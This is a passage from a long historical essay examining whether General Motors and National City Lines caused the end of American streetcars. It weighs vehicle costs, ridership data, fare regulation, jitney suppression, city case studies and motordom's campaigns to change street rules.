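The bus is cheapest on the quiet route and the streetcar on the busiest, whatever the state of the track. On the middle route, the streetcar is cheapest if its track is sound, but if the track needs replacing, the trolleybus is cheapest and the bus is second. If a conductor added 1.5 cents per passenger, the streetcar would be the most expensive vehicle in every column, even on sound track.

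The streetcar is always cheaper here on running costs alone, at 2 cents against 3 for the bus, but once the cost of new track is included for every line, it is cheaper only on the busiest route. Money a company spent on rails in 1910 is sunk, because the company can't get it back whichever vehicle it chooses, so it should not affect the choice. New rails are a future cost, just as new buses are. Slater argues that many companies mistakenly kept running streetcars because they could not bear to write off their track.

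The comparison therefore depends on the condition of each city's track. Butte and Beaumont, where Guilbault says the owners had recently spent heavily on their streetcar lines, probably belong in the sound-track row. But they were small cities, and if their routes were quiet, a bus might still have been cheaper. Bianco reports that by the mid-1940s track had deteriorated badly in most places, so more and more lines were moving into the bottom row, and falling ridership was also moving them to the left.

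Most companies could not borrow enough to buy whichever vehicle was cheapest over its life, although the example assumes they could. Bianco gives prices of $14,000 to $15,000 for early PCC cars, $9,000 to $14,000 for a city's first trolleybuses, and $1,000 to $10,000 for motor buses. Electric vehicles lasted longer. Bianco concludes that buses were uneconomical in the long run but cheaper in the short run, which was all that mattered to companies struggling to pay their debts. GM and its partners could have some influence on the choice of vehicle even if the bus was no better, because they put money into NCL on condition that it bought no electric vehicles.

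### The missing trolleybuses

St. Clair's strongest argument, based on what NCL didn't buy, is that GM's behaviour makes little sense unless it wanted to shut out electric vehicles. The argument replies to critics of foreclosure theory, such as the legal scholar Robert Bork, who doubted that a firm gains by forcing an inferior product on a customer it controls, since the customer's extra costs come back to the firm.

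When NCL was formed in 1936, GM was the largest American maker of trolleybuses. If it had wanted only to corner the market in supplies, it could have sold NCL trolleybuses for the routes that suited them and motor buses for the rest. Instead, GM stopped making trolleybuses, and NCL, with one minor exception, put motor buses on all its lines, however busy. St. Clair thinks trolleybuses must have been the better choice on at least some of those lines.

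Bianco notes that NCL ran both streetcars and buses in Los Angeles and St. Louis. Wilkins (1995), writing in a magazine sympathetic to electric railways, reports that the Los Angeles Railway had decided before the war that only three of its streetcar lines were worth keeping, and that NCL went on running five. In Baltimore and St. Louis the last streetcars ran into the early 1960s. This weakens the claim that NCL replaced all its streetcars with buses regardless of traffic, but doesn't rule it out, since Wilkins also has no doubt that NCL meant to abandon them all eventually.

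The size of the cities is a bigger problem for St. Clair. Wilkins says that every city NCL entered in the 1930s except Tulsa had fewer than 100,000 people, and the smallest had 17,000. Few lines in cities that small can have needed a full bus every three minutes, even at rush hour. By Guernsey's curves, the motor bus would have been cheapest on most of them, so an honest manager with no ties to GM might have converted every line to buses.

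Whether a trolleybus was cheaper than a motor bus depended on how many vehicles shared the cost of the wires. In 1934 Commercial Motor calculated costs for a British service running 35 vehicles an hour. Overhead equipment added only 0.34 old pence a mile to the cost of a trolleybus, for a total of 13.11 pence, compared with 13.37 for a diesel bus and 14.25 for a petrol bus. On a route with four vehicles an hour, the same wires would have added about 3 pence a mile, making the trolleybus more expensive than either bus. If nothing else changed, the trolleybus would have been cheaper than the petrol bus above about eight vehicles an hour and cheaper than the diesel above about twenty. These thresholds are rough, and British costs may not carry over to Ohio, but twenty vehicles an hour is not far from Guernsey's threshold.

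Diesel buses took over much of the trolleybus's market. GM introduced its diesel bus in 1936, the year it stopped making trolleybuses, and may simply have backed the product it expected to win. But Kyes's testimony shows that buyers were not yet convinced, which fits Jones's theory that GM used NCL to create a market for diesels. According to Bianco, however, the propulsion clause in NCL's contracts did not allow diesels until the early 1940s, which is a problem for that theory. The clause is more easily explained as protection for the oil companies, which could not sell fuel for trolleybuses.

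Defenders of the bus also point to its flexibility. A company could move a bus route overnight, or extend it into a new suburb, without stringing wire. Cost-per-mile figures leave out this advantage, so St. Clair's comparison may undervalue the bus. But flexibility mattered most on new and changing routes, and the case for trolleybuses was strongest on busy main streets, which stay busy for decades.

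Trolleybuses stayed on the market after GM withdrew, and San Francisco bought a fleet of them after the war. Yet they nearly disappeared from the country. The Public Purpose's *US Trolley Bus Rankings 1996*, which uses federal data, lists only five operators, in San Francisco, Philadelphia, Seattle, Boston and Dayton. NCL reached only about a tenth of American transit systems, so its contracts can't explain the disappearance in most cities. GM might have hurt the trolleybus everywhere by giving up its own model and then dominating the bus market, as Jones suggests, but that is harder to prove.

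The foreclosure argument is most plausible for the larger cities that NCL entered later, such as Baltimore, St. Louis, Los Angeles and Oakland. Some routes there were busy enough for electric vehicles to compete on cost, and NCL was bound by contract, at least on paper, not to buy them. Even in these cities, the contracts may have kept trolleybuses rather than streetcars off many routes, and a city that switched to trolleybuses would still have torn up its rails.

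## Would the streetcars have gone without General Motors?

Most streetcars would have gone without General Motors. By 1937 half of the American cities with public transport ran nothing but buses, and NCL had reached only a few of them. Streetcars also disappeared from large American cities that NCL never entered, and from British cities, where GM ran no buses. The timing is harder to judge for each system. NCL may have closed some lines years early, although in Los Angeles it kept more lines than the previous owner had planned to.

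### A decline that began in 1920

According to Slater, American streetcar ridership fell from a peak of 13.8 billion in 1920 to 11.8 billion in 1929, seven years before NCL became a holding company. Motor bus ridership rose from almost nothing to 2.6 billion over the same years, a larger gain than the streetcars' loss. Slater infers that the bus started the streetcar's decline and the family car contributed later, since combined bus and streetcar ridership kept growing until 1926. Some of that growth may be double counting, because many of the new buses fed streetcar lines. Saltzman and Solomon (1973), in *Jitney Operations in the United States*, warn that the statistics of the time did not identify passengers who transferred between kinds of vehicle.

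Small cities switched first. According to the trade magazine *Bus Transportation*, Slater's source, 10% of cities had only buses in 1924, 20% in 1929 and 50% in 1937, when only 39 cities, or 4%, still relied on streetcars alone. GM took control of Yellow Truck and Coach in 1925, so it could have had little to do with the first 10%. NCL had little to do with the rest either. If 39 cities were 4%, there were about 975 in all, and nearly 490 of them had only buses. NCL operated in just 27 cities as late as April 1939, so it can account for at most one in eighteen. GM's own influence went further, since it sold buses to anyone who wanted them and had begun buying transit companies around 1932.

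The timing is much weaker evidence about big cities. *Impact on Transit Patronage of Cessation or Inauguration of Rail Service* (Tennyson, 1989) reports that streetcars carried 9.4 billion passengers in 1945 and 1.2 billion in 1955. Petrol rationing had inflated the 1945 figure, but much of the old industry was clearly still running then. So the worst of the collapse came after NCL had moved into the larger cities, and the early closures in small towns can't show whether the collapse would have happened anyway.

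### How much of the country did NCL reach?

According to the government's indictment, the NCL group operated in 45 cities, which is just under 5% of 975 and about half the share that Post's estimate implies. Neither figure measures how many streetcar systems the group closed. *The Tracks They Tore Up* (2026), a blog history, says the group dismantled streetcars in at least 45 cities, but that is the number of cities where it ran transit of any kind. Span's count of 23 companies that lost all their streetcars is a better measure of closures, though Wilkins notes that some of the cities had lost their streetcars before NCL arrived.

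A count of cities also understates NCL's weight, because Kalamazoo counts as much as Los Angeles. Tennyson lists the systems that had ties to bus makers or oil companies, which had 7,574 rail cars in 1948. The whole country had 36,377 electric rail vehicles in 1945, so the listed systems' share would be about a fifth. This figure is rough, partly because Tennyson's list is wider than NCL. It includes Minneapolis, Kansas City and New Jersey, as well as Philadelphia, which NCL bought only in 1954. On the other hand, the national total includes subway cars and was falling by 1948, so the listed systems' share of streetcars was probably higher than a fifth. NCL alone might have had a tenth of the country's streetcars at some point, or somewhat more.

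The natural way to settle the question would be to test statistically whether cities lost their streetcars sooner if NCL owned the transit company, but nobody appears to have published such a test. St. Clair's study, the best-known quantitative work on the subject, compares types of vehicle rather than owners. A good test would need the date each city closed its lines, the age of its track and the traffic on its routes. It would also have to account for NCL seeking out cities where streetcars were already failing. Otherwise it would overstate NCL's effect by including closures that were coming anyway.

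A crude comparison of big cities with and without NCL is possible. Wilkins lists 24 large cities or areas where nobody has documented any role for NCL, among them Chicago, Detroit, Cleveland, Washington, Atlanta, Dallas and Seattle. By 1973, Saltzman and Solomon could name six American cities that still had streetcars. Five of them (Boston, Newark, Pittsburgh, San Francisco and New Orleans) are on Wilkins's list or in an area on it. The sixth was Philadelphia, one of NCL's five large systems. About a fifth of each group therefore kept some streetcars. The numbers are tiny and don't measure how fast the other systems closed, but they show no sign of an NCL effect.

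Next City's *The Key to Surviving the Great American Streetcar Closures* reports that streetcar lines with some segments separated from cars and trucks were much more likely to last into this century. Wilkins also attributes most of the survivals to tunnels and subways, and the occasional one to political accident.

### Were the other cities free of GM?

The comparison works only if GM left the other cities alone, and Span thinks it didn't. Citing documents released under the Freedom of Information Act, he writes that GM would promise to deposit money in a transit company's bank if the bank discouraged the company from buying more streetcars. He also repeats an allegation that easy credit from GM's finance arm persuaded the criminals who controlled the Twin Cities company, in Minneapolis and St. Paul, to scrap a modern fleet. Some of the company's officers later went to prison. In San Francisco,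 according to a comment on Market Street Railway's *GM Conspiracy to Kill Streetcars?* that cites a history of the city's system, the consultant who carried out the conversion had been a sales manager for GM's bus subsidiary and the first president of NCL.

Span names no bank in the first story, and a reader's comment is weak evidence. But all of this is plausible for a company that sold buses as aggressively as GM did, so big American cities after 1932 are not a clean control group.

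In several of them, though, someone other than GM clearly made the decision. In 1933 San Antonio became the first major American city to depend entirely on motor buses, after its government offered the transit company money to give up streetcars. In Washington, by Span's account, Congress ordered the streetcars off the streets over the strong objections of the company's owners. Governments also pressured NCL's companies. Wilkins reports that Baltimore wanted streetcars off its narrow downtown streets, and that California wanted the Oakland company's trains off the Bay Bridge to make room for more cars.

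Britain is a cleaner comparison. Slater reports that GM had no part in running British buses, yet operators there abandoned 18 street railways by 1930, another 28 between 1931 and 1935, and 11 more by 1939. Wilkins sees the same pattern in Canada, where NCL had no influence, though Toronto bought second-hand PCC cars and kept running them. These closures show that streetcars could disappear without GM, but not that any particular American line would have closed when it did. British operators also charged by distance, so the American flat fare can't fully explain the decline either.

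### Nickel fares, paving and a law about power companies

American street railways had accepted their franchise duties when they expected no competition. Schrag (2002) writes in *Urban Mass Transit in the United States* that they had often also pledged to clear snow from the streets and keep two men on every vehicle, and that most had promised never to charge more than a nickel. The promoters who merged small lines into city-wide monopolies had loaded the merged companies with debt and "watered" stock, meaning shares worth more on paper than the assets behind them. Many companies overcrowded their cars and bribed officials, so they had few supporters when they needed help.

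Streetcar companies needed higher fares from 1917, as prices rose sharply and wages doubled during and just after the First World War. Suppose a company carried 10 million passengers a year at five cents each, for an income of $500,000, and spent $450,000, including $250,000 on wages. Doubling wages would raise its costs to $700,000 even if its other costs stayed the same, and it would need a seven-cent fare to break even. Companies pleaded with state legislatures for increases, usually without success. By 1919 the street railways of New York, Buffalo, New Orleans, Denver, St. Louis, Pittsburgh and several other cities were in receivership, run by court-appointed managers. President Wilson set up a federal commission, which thought the industry could still cover its costs, but only after a thorough reform of its regulation, labour relations and finances.

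A streetcar company that couldn't raise its fare could still save on maintenance. Market Street Railway describes operators cutting it year after year, until cars, track and wires were decrepit. The company then faced a large bill for new rails or paving all at once, which gave it a reason to consider buses. Many laws and taxes also applied only to streetcars, and a bus company did not have to pave the street or clear its snow. During the Depression, the federal government paid for road building to create jobs but discouraged spending on streets with streetcar tracks, according to Wilkins. So a city that wanted federal money to repave a main street had a reason to want the rails gone.

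The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 also weakened the streetcars by making utilities sell their transit lines. Local power companies had built or bought many of these lines and sold them electricity at a profit. Span explains that the companies could also set a line's losses against their own taxes, which amounted to a subsidy. The Act was meant to break up the holding companies that controlled the electricity industry, but it ended this support just as the lines' equipment was wearing out. Span wonders whether GM was involved in the law but offers no evidence, and Wilkins points out that utilities were already looking for buyers for failing lines in small cities before Congress acted.

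The Act also hurt streetcars in cities that NCL never entered. Tennyson names Atlanta, Milwaukee, Portland, Pittsburgh, Tampa and Washington as places where utilities had to give up either their power or their transit business. Most could not find buyers until wartime profits made transit look attractive, well after the 1938 deadline. Milwaukee's utility gave its shareholders stock in the transit company instead. In Pittsburgh, speculators bought the company and paid out its modernisation fund as dividends. Even without NCL, some transit companies would have gone to buyers like Pittsburgh's rather than to patient owners, and others would have gone bankrupt.

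### The jitneys

Two decades before NCL, the street railways were the incumbents, and they tried to stamp out a rival, the jitney. By 1911 a man in Los Angeles was driving a five-seat Ford along a trolley line and picking up passengers bound for suburbs such as Long Beach. The fare was a nickel, then known in slang as a "jitney", and the cars took the same name. The idea caught on in Los Angeles in mid-1914, during a recession, when many men had a fairly new car but no job. By the end of the year the city had 800 jitneys, and other cities from Maine to California soon had them.

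Jitneys were faster and more frequent than streetcars, and everyone got a seat. In Paterson, Bridgeport and Detroit they took up to half the rush-hour passengers on the routes where they ran. The Los Angeles Railway may have lost a quarter of its revenue. The companies had a fair complaint, since a flat fare made short rides pay for long ones and the jitneys competed for the short ones. Jitneys were also free to run only during busy hours and on the busy end of a route, while the franchise required streetcars to run the whole line all day. Slater thinks companies could have beaten the jitneys by charging three cents in the inner city and more further out, but neither the public nor local politicians would give up the five-cent fare.

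So the companies went to the authorities. The Mackinac Center, a free-market institute, quotes their trade journal calling the jitney "a malignant growth" and "this Frankenstein of transportation", phrases it takes from a 1972 article by Ross Eckert and George Hilton. Some places made jitneys stop at every intersection or stay below ten miles an hour. Some let them run only on alternate days, depending on whether their number plates were odd or even, and others required them to carry city employees free. The worst burden was the liability bond, a kind of compulsory insurance, which often cost a quarter to a half of a driver's net earnings. The bond and minimum-hours rules together drove out everyone who worked part time.

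The number of jitneys fell from an estimated 62,000 at the 1915 peak to 39,000 in January 1916 and about 6,000 by the end of that year. Saltzman and Solomon give 24,000 for 1916, a figure from a magazine that counted its subscribers and assumed an equal number of drivers didn't subscribe. Both sets of figures could be right, since the total was falling all year. Regulation was one cause of the decline, but many drivers had also never allowed for the cost of wearing out their cars and had no money to replace them, and parts and fuel ran short.

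The railways intended this result and had the means to get it. They failed to stop the motor bus, which by 1929 had about a fifth of all riders, but they largely stopped independent drivers from competing with them. Many of the rules were still in force in 1973, when Saltzman and Solomon worried that they would block new dial-a-ride services. In the 1930s Los Angeles voted on a proposal to hand all transit to individually owned jitney buses, and the streetcar companies only narrowly defeated it. In St. Louis, where jitney owners had formed an association, their cars still carried about 70% of midday passengers in 1957 on the routes where they competed. The public transit operator bought them out in 1965.

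After defeating the small operators, the street railway companies gradually adopted the bus themselves. They had been slow to do so partly because they had invested so much in rails. London had more than 3,000 motor buses by 1914, but a bus salesman at the American street railways' convention in 1922 still found the mood very hostile. Electric railway companies owned 370 buses that year. By 1927 they owned 8,277, well before GM began buying transit companies.

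### New Jersey lets them compete

Bus travel grew quickly in New Jersey, where the authorities let jitneys survive. A 1916 law allowed cities to license and tax jitneys and required them to carry insurance, but the terms were bearable. Newark's bus ridership rose from 8 million in 1917 to 37 million in 1919. By 1922 New Jersey had 27% of the country's buses but only 3% of its people.

Thomas McCarter, the president of the Public Service Railway, fought the "bastard competition" from jitneys for years. In 1920 he sued 36 operators and lost. The next year the legislature put new operators under state control but let existing ones carry on. The existing operators pooled their takings and offered free transfers. Jitney ridership on routes that competed with the railway rose from 78 million in 1920 to 141 million in 1922.

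The company carried a record 362 million streetcar riders in 1920 and about 400 million in 1923. But it had been losing money since 1918, and in 1921 regulators allowed it a fare of only eight cents when it had asked for ten. In 1923 McCarter said that nobody whose judgement deserved respect believed the jitney bus could ever replace the electric railway. That August his streetcar workers went on strike, and Newark's buses, with some outside help, carried more than twice their usual number of passengers.

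McCarter then bought out most of his competitors. By 1925 Public Service ran 800 of New Jersey's 1,623 city buses and had started closing its smaller streetcar lines. It had adopted the bus because customers had chosen it, and the company regained its monopoly. In Hudson County, though, the mayor of Jersey City protected the jitneys, and dozens of tiny operators were still in business in 1973. Slater cites New Jersey as evidence that regulation held the bus back elsewhere. It probably did, but New Jersey was also crowded and next to New York, which must have helped new bus lines fill their seats.

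### New York

In New York, politicians had turned against the streetcars long before GM invested there. John Hylan, mayor from 1918 to 1925, had lost a job with an elevated railway as a young man and held a grudge against the transit companies. The Hearst newspapers backed him. In 1920 Hylan's commissioner of plant and structures said that the trolley belonged in "the limbo of discarded things". The mayor refused to let fares rise above five cents, while the companies paid special franchise taxes, cleared snow and repaved streets well beyond their own rails. In 1923 the president of one company wrote to him in an open letter, "you have blocked every effort at transit relief".

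In 1924, New York Railways offered to replace 46 miles of track with buses. It had been in receivership since the end of the First World War and had last bought new equipment for its 1,500 streetcars in 1914. Two smaller companies failed in 1932 and 1933, and buses replaced their streetcars without GM's help. But GM then invested in three of Manhattan's operators, which bought GM buses, and its affiliate Omnibus converted the New York Railways routes to buses in 1936.

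Riders seemed to like the change. Ridership on those routes rose 62% in the first year, though the new buses replaced a fleet more than twenty years old and the country was recovering from the worst of the Depression. After that, the city needed no prompting from GM. Wilkins says that officials forced the other two major streetcar systems to convert, including one that had bought modern PCC cars. Mayor Fiorello La Guardia, who had fought for buses through the 1930s, praised them as faster, quieter and more comfortable.

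GM may still have affected when the conversion happened. Twelve years passed between the company's offer and the conversion, and a bankrupt company could hardly have bought hundreds of buses without outside money. If GM had stayed out, Manhattan might have kept some of its worn-out streetcars for a few more years, until another lender or bus maker financed the switch.

### Los Angeles

Los Angeles, Snell's main example, had two separate streetcar systems. The Pacific Electric's Red Cars ran out to distant towns, and the Southern Pacific Railroad owned them from 1910 to 1953. The Los Angeles Railway's Yellow Cars served the city and carried many more people. Huntington bought that company in 1898, and it passed to his estate when he died in 1927. The estate sold it to NCL in 1944, according to KCET's *End Of The Line* (2011), although some accounts say 1945. A reader of Market Street Railway's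 article recalls a retired manager of the estate explaining that the estate no longer wanted its money in anything that had to be fed or painted.

Both companies were running buses long before that. The Pacific Electric built its first in 1916. In 1923 it bought 81 from the White company, some of them to replace rail lines, and people in the trade believed this was the largest bus order ever placed. The same year the two companies set up a joint bus operation, after the city's Board of Public Utilities had recommended 24 bus lines. The board estimated that track, paving, power and depreciation took four cents of every five-cent streetcar fare. The local historian Nathan, in the polemic *No, Everyone, there was No Los Angeles Streetcar Conspiracy*, writes that buses first replaced Red Cars in 1925 and Yellow Cars in 1930, the year the two companies' buses carried 29 million passengers.

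In the 1930s the state's railroad commission advised the Pacific Electric to modernise some lines and abandon the rest. The company showed some interest in running trains down the middle of the new freeways, but the Southern Pacific could not or would not pay. Nathan's claim that NCL never touched a Red Car is nearly true, but in 1940 NCL's West Coast affiliate took over the Pacific Electric's local streetcars in Glendale and Pasadena and replaced them with buses.

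The end of the Red Cars gives the conspiracy account slightly more support. In 1953 the Southern Pacific sold the passenger business to Jesse Haugh, who had worked for that same NCL affiliate. Haugh bought the company but only rented its downtown terminal, substations and some of its wires, with no rent due for two years. The coming rent made electric trains look more expensive on paper, which strengthened his case when he asked the state for permission to close lines. His first new buses were GM models built for NCL's Oakland company. Span suspects that GM was behind the deal but concedes that nobody has proved it. Most of the rail system had already closed before the sale.

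A public agency, the Los Angeles Metropolitan Transit Authority, closed the city's last streetcar lines. It took over both systems in 1958 and had converted every Red Car line except Long Beach to buses by 1959, according to Bicknell, in *April 8*. The Long Beach line closed in April 1961. The *Los Angeles Times* reported then that the authority was "unsentimentally" bringing in four new bus lines, according to Metro Library's *50 Years Ago This Week* (2011). The five remaining Yellow Car lines ran until 31 March 1963. The authority put diesel buses on two trolleybus lines at the same time, according to Metro Library's *Los Angeles Railway (1895-1958)*.

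NCL had kept those lines running longer than its predecessor's plans suggested, perhaps partly because federal investigators were watching. Even without NCL, the Yellow Cars would probably not have lasted much beyond 1963.

Riders lost something when buses replaced rail. The Long Beach line carried 5.2 million passengers a year at the end. The buses that replaced it carried 4.1 million in their first year and 3.8 million in their second, even though they ran more often. Tennyson attributes such losses largely to the change of vehicle. If that is right, a public authority drove Red Car passengers away by replacing rail with buses, as Snell accused GM of doing, though some of them would no doubt have bought cars anyway.

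## Did Americans choose the car, or was the choice shaped for them?

By 1929, three years before General Motors set up a subsidiary to buy transit companies, Americans had registered 23 million cars. National City Lines had nothing to do with those purchases, and GM's only part was to sell some of the cars. But buyers were choosing between vehicles that shared the same streets, and motordom, the coalition of car clubs, dealers and manufacturers, spent the 1920s changing street rules in the car's favour. The demand was real, and most of the growth in car ownership came before these campaigns could have had much effect. The new rules probably had less effect on demand than on how fast people could drive in cities, who had to give way, and how well streetcars could run in the same traffic.

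### More cars, at lower prices

Slater puts car registrations at 8.1 million in 1920 and 23.1 million in 1929. According to the economists Eli, Hausman and Rhode, the country had 6 cars for every 100 people at the end of 1919 and 19 at the end of 1929. Over the same decade, the number per 100 people rose from 12 to 31 in California and from 2 to 9 in Alabama.

The falling price of cars seems to explain only part of their spread. Ford charged $850 for a Model T in 1908 and $269 by 1923, but Americans added nearly ten million more cars between 1923 and 1929, when the price had little further to fall. Rising incomes presumably explain some of that later growth, and changes to the streets may explain some too.

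In 1920 Paul Shoup, president of the Pacific Electric, the largest interurban railway in the country, mistakenly told a trade journal that competition from the car had peaked and was declining. Metro Primary Resources' *When Los Angeles was declared to have hit "Peak Car"…in 1920!* reprints the interview. He thought the rising cost of cars, tyres and petrol was putting people off, the novelty of driving was fading, and drivers were noticing how dangerous crowded highways were and how hard it was to park.

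He had an interest in saying so, and he was badly wrong. Morrison (2021) reports in *Hate permit parking and pricey lots?* that Los Angeles County had about 162,000 cars in 1920 and 806,000 in 1930. Still, two of Shoup's reasons were danger and parking, which a city could make better or worse for drivers.

### Bottles on Los Angeles

In *Bad Rail Service Began L.A.'s Auto Obsession*, Scott Bottles (1987) argues that the people of Los Angeles turned to the car because they were fed up with the streetcar companies. He describes three decades of complaints from riders that the companies ran too few streetcars, refused to build cross-town lines and bribed elected officials. Many people hoped the car makers would free them from these problems. Snell had portrayed the street railways as public-spirited victims, and Bottles says the reverse was true.

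Bottles's best evidence is the parking ban of 1920, when the Los Angeles city council banned daytime parking on downtown streets. About 30,000 cars were then crowding into downtown every weekday. Streets took up only 21.5% of the land there, compared with 44% in central Washington (Wachs, Chesney and Hwang, 2020, *A Century of Fighting Traffic Congestion in Los Angeles*). Under the ban, drivers could stop at the kerb for two minutes, and the police could arrest anyone who stayed longer.

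Merchants lost customers, and suburban women complained that they could no longer shop. Hundreds of cars covered in placards drove slowly through downtown behind the film star Clara Kimball Young. The council gave in within weeks.

Women had particular reasons to object to the ban. The historian Virginia Scharff, cited in an article on the history site Bunk, writes that men harassed women on the streetcars and that newspapers suggested women stay at home instead. Many women drove downtown to avoid the harassment. Since families expected women to do the shopping, the ban affected them most.

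It didn't take a car maker to organise this protest. But streetcar riders, who were still the majority of people coming downtown, had gained from the ban. Elkind, who writes about transit in Los Angeles, says that while the ban lasted, streetcars avoided traffic delays that had sometimes reached 60 minutes. Each merchant stood to lose a great deal from the ban, while each rider gained a little time, so the merchants were unsurprisingly louder. The repeal shows that drivers and shopkeepers had more influence on the council than riders did, but not that most people wanted the ban gone.

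In 1926, Los Angeles voters rejected a network of elevated railways by 61.3% to 38.7%, according to LAist's *A Brief History Of L.A.'s Beautiful Union Station*. The railroads wanted to keep their separate terminals and link them with elevated tracks, while the city had been demanding a single union station in court since 1916. The ballot asked voters to choose between these two plans, not between trains and cars.

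The *Los Angeles Times* campaigned against the "hideous, clattering, dusty" trestles. The rival *Examiner* used racist images to frighten voters away from a station next to Chinatown. Many voters had moved from eastern cities and disliked the elevated lines they remembered there. A highway bond was on the same ballot, and Matthew Barrett, a librarian at the city's transit agency, told LAist that people preferred spending public money on roads the government would own to helping a rich private railroad.

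So the result probably reflects distrust of the Southern Pacific and dislike of overhead tracks at least as much as enthusiasm for driving. Los Angeles also did not build the broader rapid transit plan of 1925, which called for 26 miles of subway and 85 miles of elevated line. Wachs and colleagues report that voters rejected rail plans again in 1948, 1968, 1974 and 1976, and first approved a tax for rail in 1980. But by the later votes, most voters already drove and lived in places that rail would have served poorly, so those votes are weak evidence of what people would have chosen in 1920.

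### Norton on the streets

Norton's *Street Rivals* (2007) disputes the conclusion in Bottles's book that "the public decided" in favour of the car. According to Norton, most people in 1910, including many motorists, would have agreed that streets were not for fast driving. People crossed wherever they liked, and children played in the roadway. Judges mostly sided with them, and one in Chicago ruled in 1913 that the streets belonged to the city, "not to the automobilists". The median state speed limit for cities was ten miles an hour in 1906. Speed was one of the main reasons to buy a car, so the accepted use of the street took away much of a car's appeal.

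The number of deaths gave people good reason to defend the old rules. Traffic accidents probably killed more than 210,000 Americans from 1920 to 1929, three or four times as many as in the previous decade. In cities, about three-quarters of the dead were pedestrians.

In 1923 Cincinnati voted on whether to require every car in the city to have a governor, a device that would shut off the engine at 25 miles an hour. More than 42,000 people, over a tenth of the population, had signed petitions for it. Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks* reports that the measure lost by 92,427 votes to 14,012. Opponents had raised $7,365.50 from about 2,200 donors, while supporters had $1,392.66, all of it from Walter Pentlarge, a manufacturer who had knocked down a four-year-old boy with his car in 1915.

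The lopsided spending is unlikely to explain a margin of more than six to one. The opponents included the Central Labor Council and the Academy of Medicine as well as the Chamber of Commerce. They also had a good technical objection, since a driver could get around the governor by coasting downhill in neutral. The United States then had about one car for every two households, so many who voted against the governors probably didn't own a car.

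At least two-thirds of the people who signed the petitions did not vote for the measure. The campaign may have changed their minds, or signing may have been easier than voting for something that might cost the city business.

The vote alarmed motordom. Speed governors also had support among police chiefs, with 318 in favour and 161 opposed in a magazine survey published in 1926, though the chiefs had in mind a limit of about 35 miles an hour.

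### Ridicule, statistics and a new traffic code

Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, warned in 1920 that bad publicity about accidents would lead to "almost unbearable restrictions" on drivers. He wanted to persuade people that streets were for vehicles. Laws alone did not persuade them. When police in Kansas City tried to keep pedestrians out of the roadway, some women hit the officers with parasols.

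Ridicule worked better. A "jay" was a country bumpkin, so a jaywalker was someone too backward to know how to walk in a city. Boy Scouts handed out cards telling people they had been jaywalking, and New York distributed 600,000 of them in 1923. San Francisco's safety campaign put pedestrians through mock trials in the street. In a New York parade, a Model T repeatedly bumped a clown from behind. Some pedestrians tried to fight back with the term "jay driver", but it never caught on. Norton thinks this was partly because nobody as powerful as motordom promoted it.

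Manufacturers also tried to change how newspapers reported accidents. In 1924 the National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented all the major car makers except Ford, set up a news service. Reporters filled in the chamber's forms, and the chamber decided who was to blame and sent its conclusions to the papers. George Graham, the car maker who proposed the scheme, announced before any forms had come back that pedestrians were at fault in most accidents.

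By November 1924 Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, was complaining that it had become fashionable to blame jaywalkers for 70 to 90% of accidents. Norton searched five large newspapers and found 119 articles that used any form of the word "jaywalker" in all the years up to 1922, and 124 uses in 1924 alone. The news service wasn't solely responsible for the increase, since the safety campaigns had been spreading the term for several years.

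Los Angeles put the new view into law. Its Traffic Commission included the street railways, but motor interests dominated it, and its president was Studebaker's leading salesman in the region. In 1924 the commission hired Miller McClintock, a former English teacher who was writing a doctorate on city traffic, to draft a code. The code took effect in January 1925 and required pedestrians downtown to keep to crosswalks and obey the signals.

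The Automobile Club of Southern California persuaded the city to delay enforcing the code while radio stations broadcast nightly talks about it. At first the police mostly whistled at offenders instead of fining them, so that passers-by would laugh. Motordom then promoted the code as a model for other cities.

Wachs and colleagues, drawing on Norton, report that McClintock had once believed wider streets would merely attract more vehicles. After Studebaker funded his research institute, he wrote of "the inevitable necessity to provide more room". The funding, a few more years of watching traffic grow, or both may have changed his mind.

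Motordom plainly intended to change the rules of the street, had the means to do it, and changed them permanently. Historians have received Norton's argument well. A review in the journal *Isis*, reposted by Automobile and American Life (2009), credits Norton with showing that interest groups decided how Americans would use the car. It does not follow that these groups also decided how many Americans would buy one.

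### How a street rule can change what people buy

An example with invented numbers shows how the two are connected. Suppose 1,000 people travel to the centre of a town every morning, and each takes whichever vehicle is faster. On an empty street the streetcar takes 30 minutes and a car takes 25. Every 40 cars on the street add a minute to both trips, because streetcars and cars share the same traffic. The car is always five minutes faster, so everyone drives, and the trip takes 50 minutes. If everyone had taken the streetcar, it would have taken 30.

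Suppose instead that the council keeps cars off the tracks, so the streetcar always takes 30 minutes. People switch to cars only until 200 of them are driving, because at that point the car takes 30 minutes too. Or suppose the council bans parking in the centre, and drivers have to walk ten minutes from their cars. Then the streetcar is five minutes faster however many people drive, so nobody drives.

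The same people, with the same tastes and vehicles, end up with 1,000 drivers, 200 or none. Nobody is making a mistake, because the sensible choice for each person depends on the rule and on what everyone else is doing. Speed limits and pedestrians' rights also affect which choice is sensible. If cars could go no faster than horses and had to stop for anyone who stepped into the road, the 25-minute car trip might take 40 minutes.

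Something like this happened in Los Angeles. Wachs and colleagues describe cars crowding the tracks and slowing the streetcars, which led people to buy more cars to escape the unreliable service.

But the example leaves out much of what made cars attractive. Los Angeles streetcars ran mainly to and from the centre, so a downtown parking ban could not have made them more useful for trips between suburbs. Cars were also good for outings in the country, which city rules did little to affect.

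The rules in the example also come from outside, but drivers in a real city can vote to change them. A parking ban might have lasted in 1910, when few people had cars. By 1920 a ban faced a parade of angry car owners and opposition from the shops that depended on them.

### The "love affair"

The view that Americans simply wanted cars is usually summed up as "America's love affair with the automobile". The Washington Post's *The myth of the American love affair with cars* traces the phrase to a 1961 episode of the *DuPont Show of the Week*, a television programme sponsored by the chemical company DuPont, which then owned 23% of General Motors. In it, the comedian Groucho Marx told the history of the car as a romance between a driver and a girl called Lizzie that ended in marriage. Norton told the newspaper that the phrase was one of the greatest public relations coups of all time.

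The programme also covered early opposition to the car, according to the synopsis in Periscope Film's *Merrily We Roll Along*. It mentioned that many people had protested, and described drivers who had to stop at crossroads, shout and fire a gun. In a comedian's story of a courtship, such rules would have looked like quaint obstacles to the match rather than one side's position in a serious dispute over who could use the street.

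The origin of the phrase "love affair" shows that a company with a large stake in GM promoted a flattering account of why Americans drive. The phrase also spread into serious history. In 1984 John Rae, a leading historian of the American car industry, wrote of Americans' love affair with the motor vehicle.

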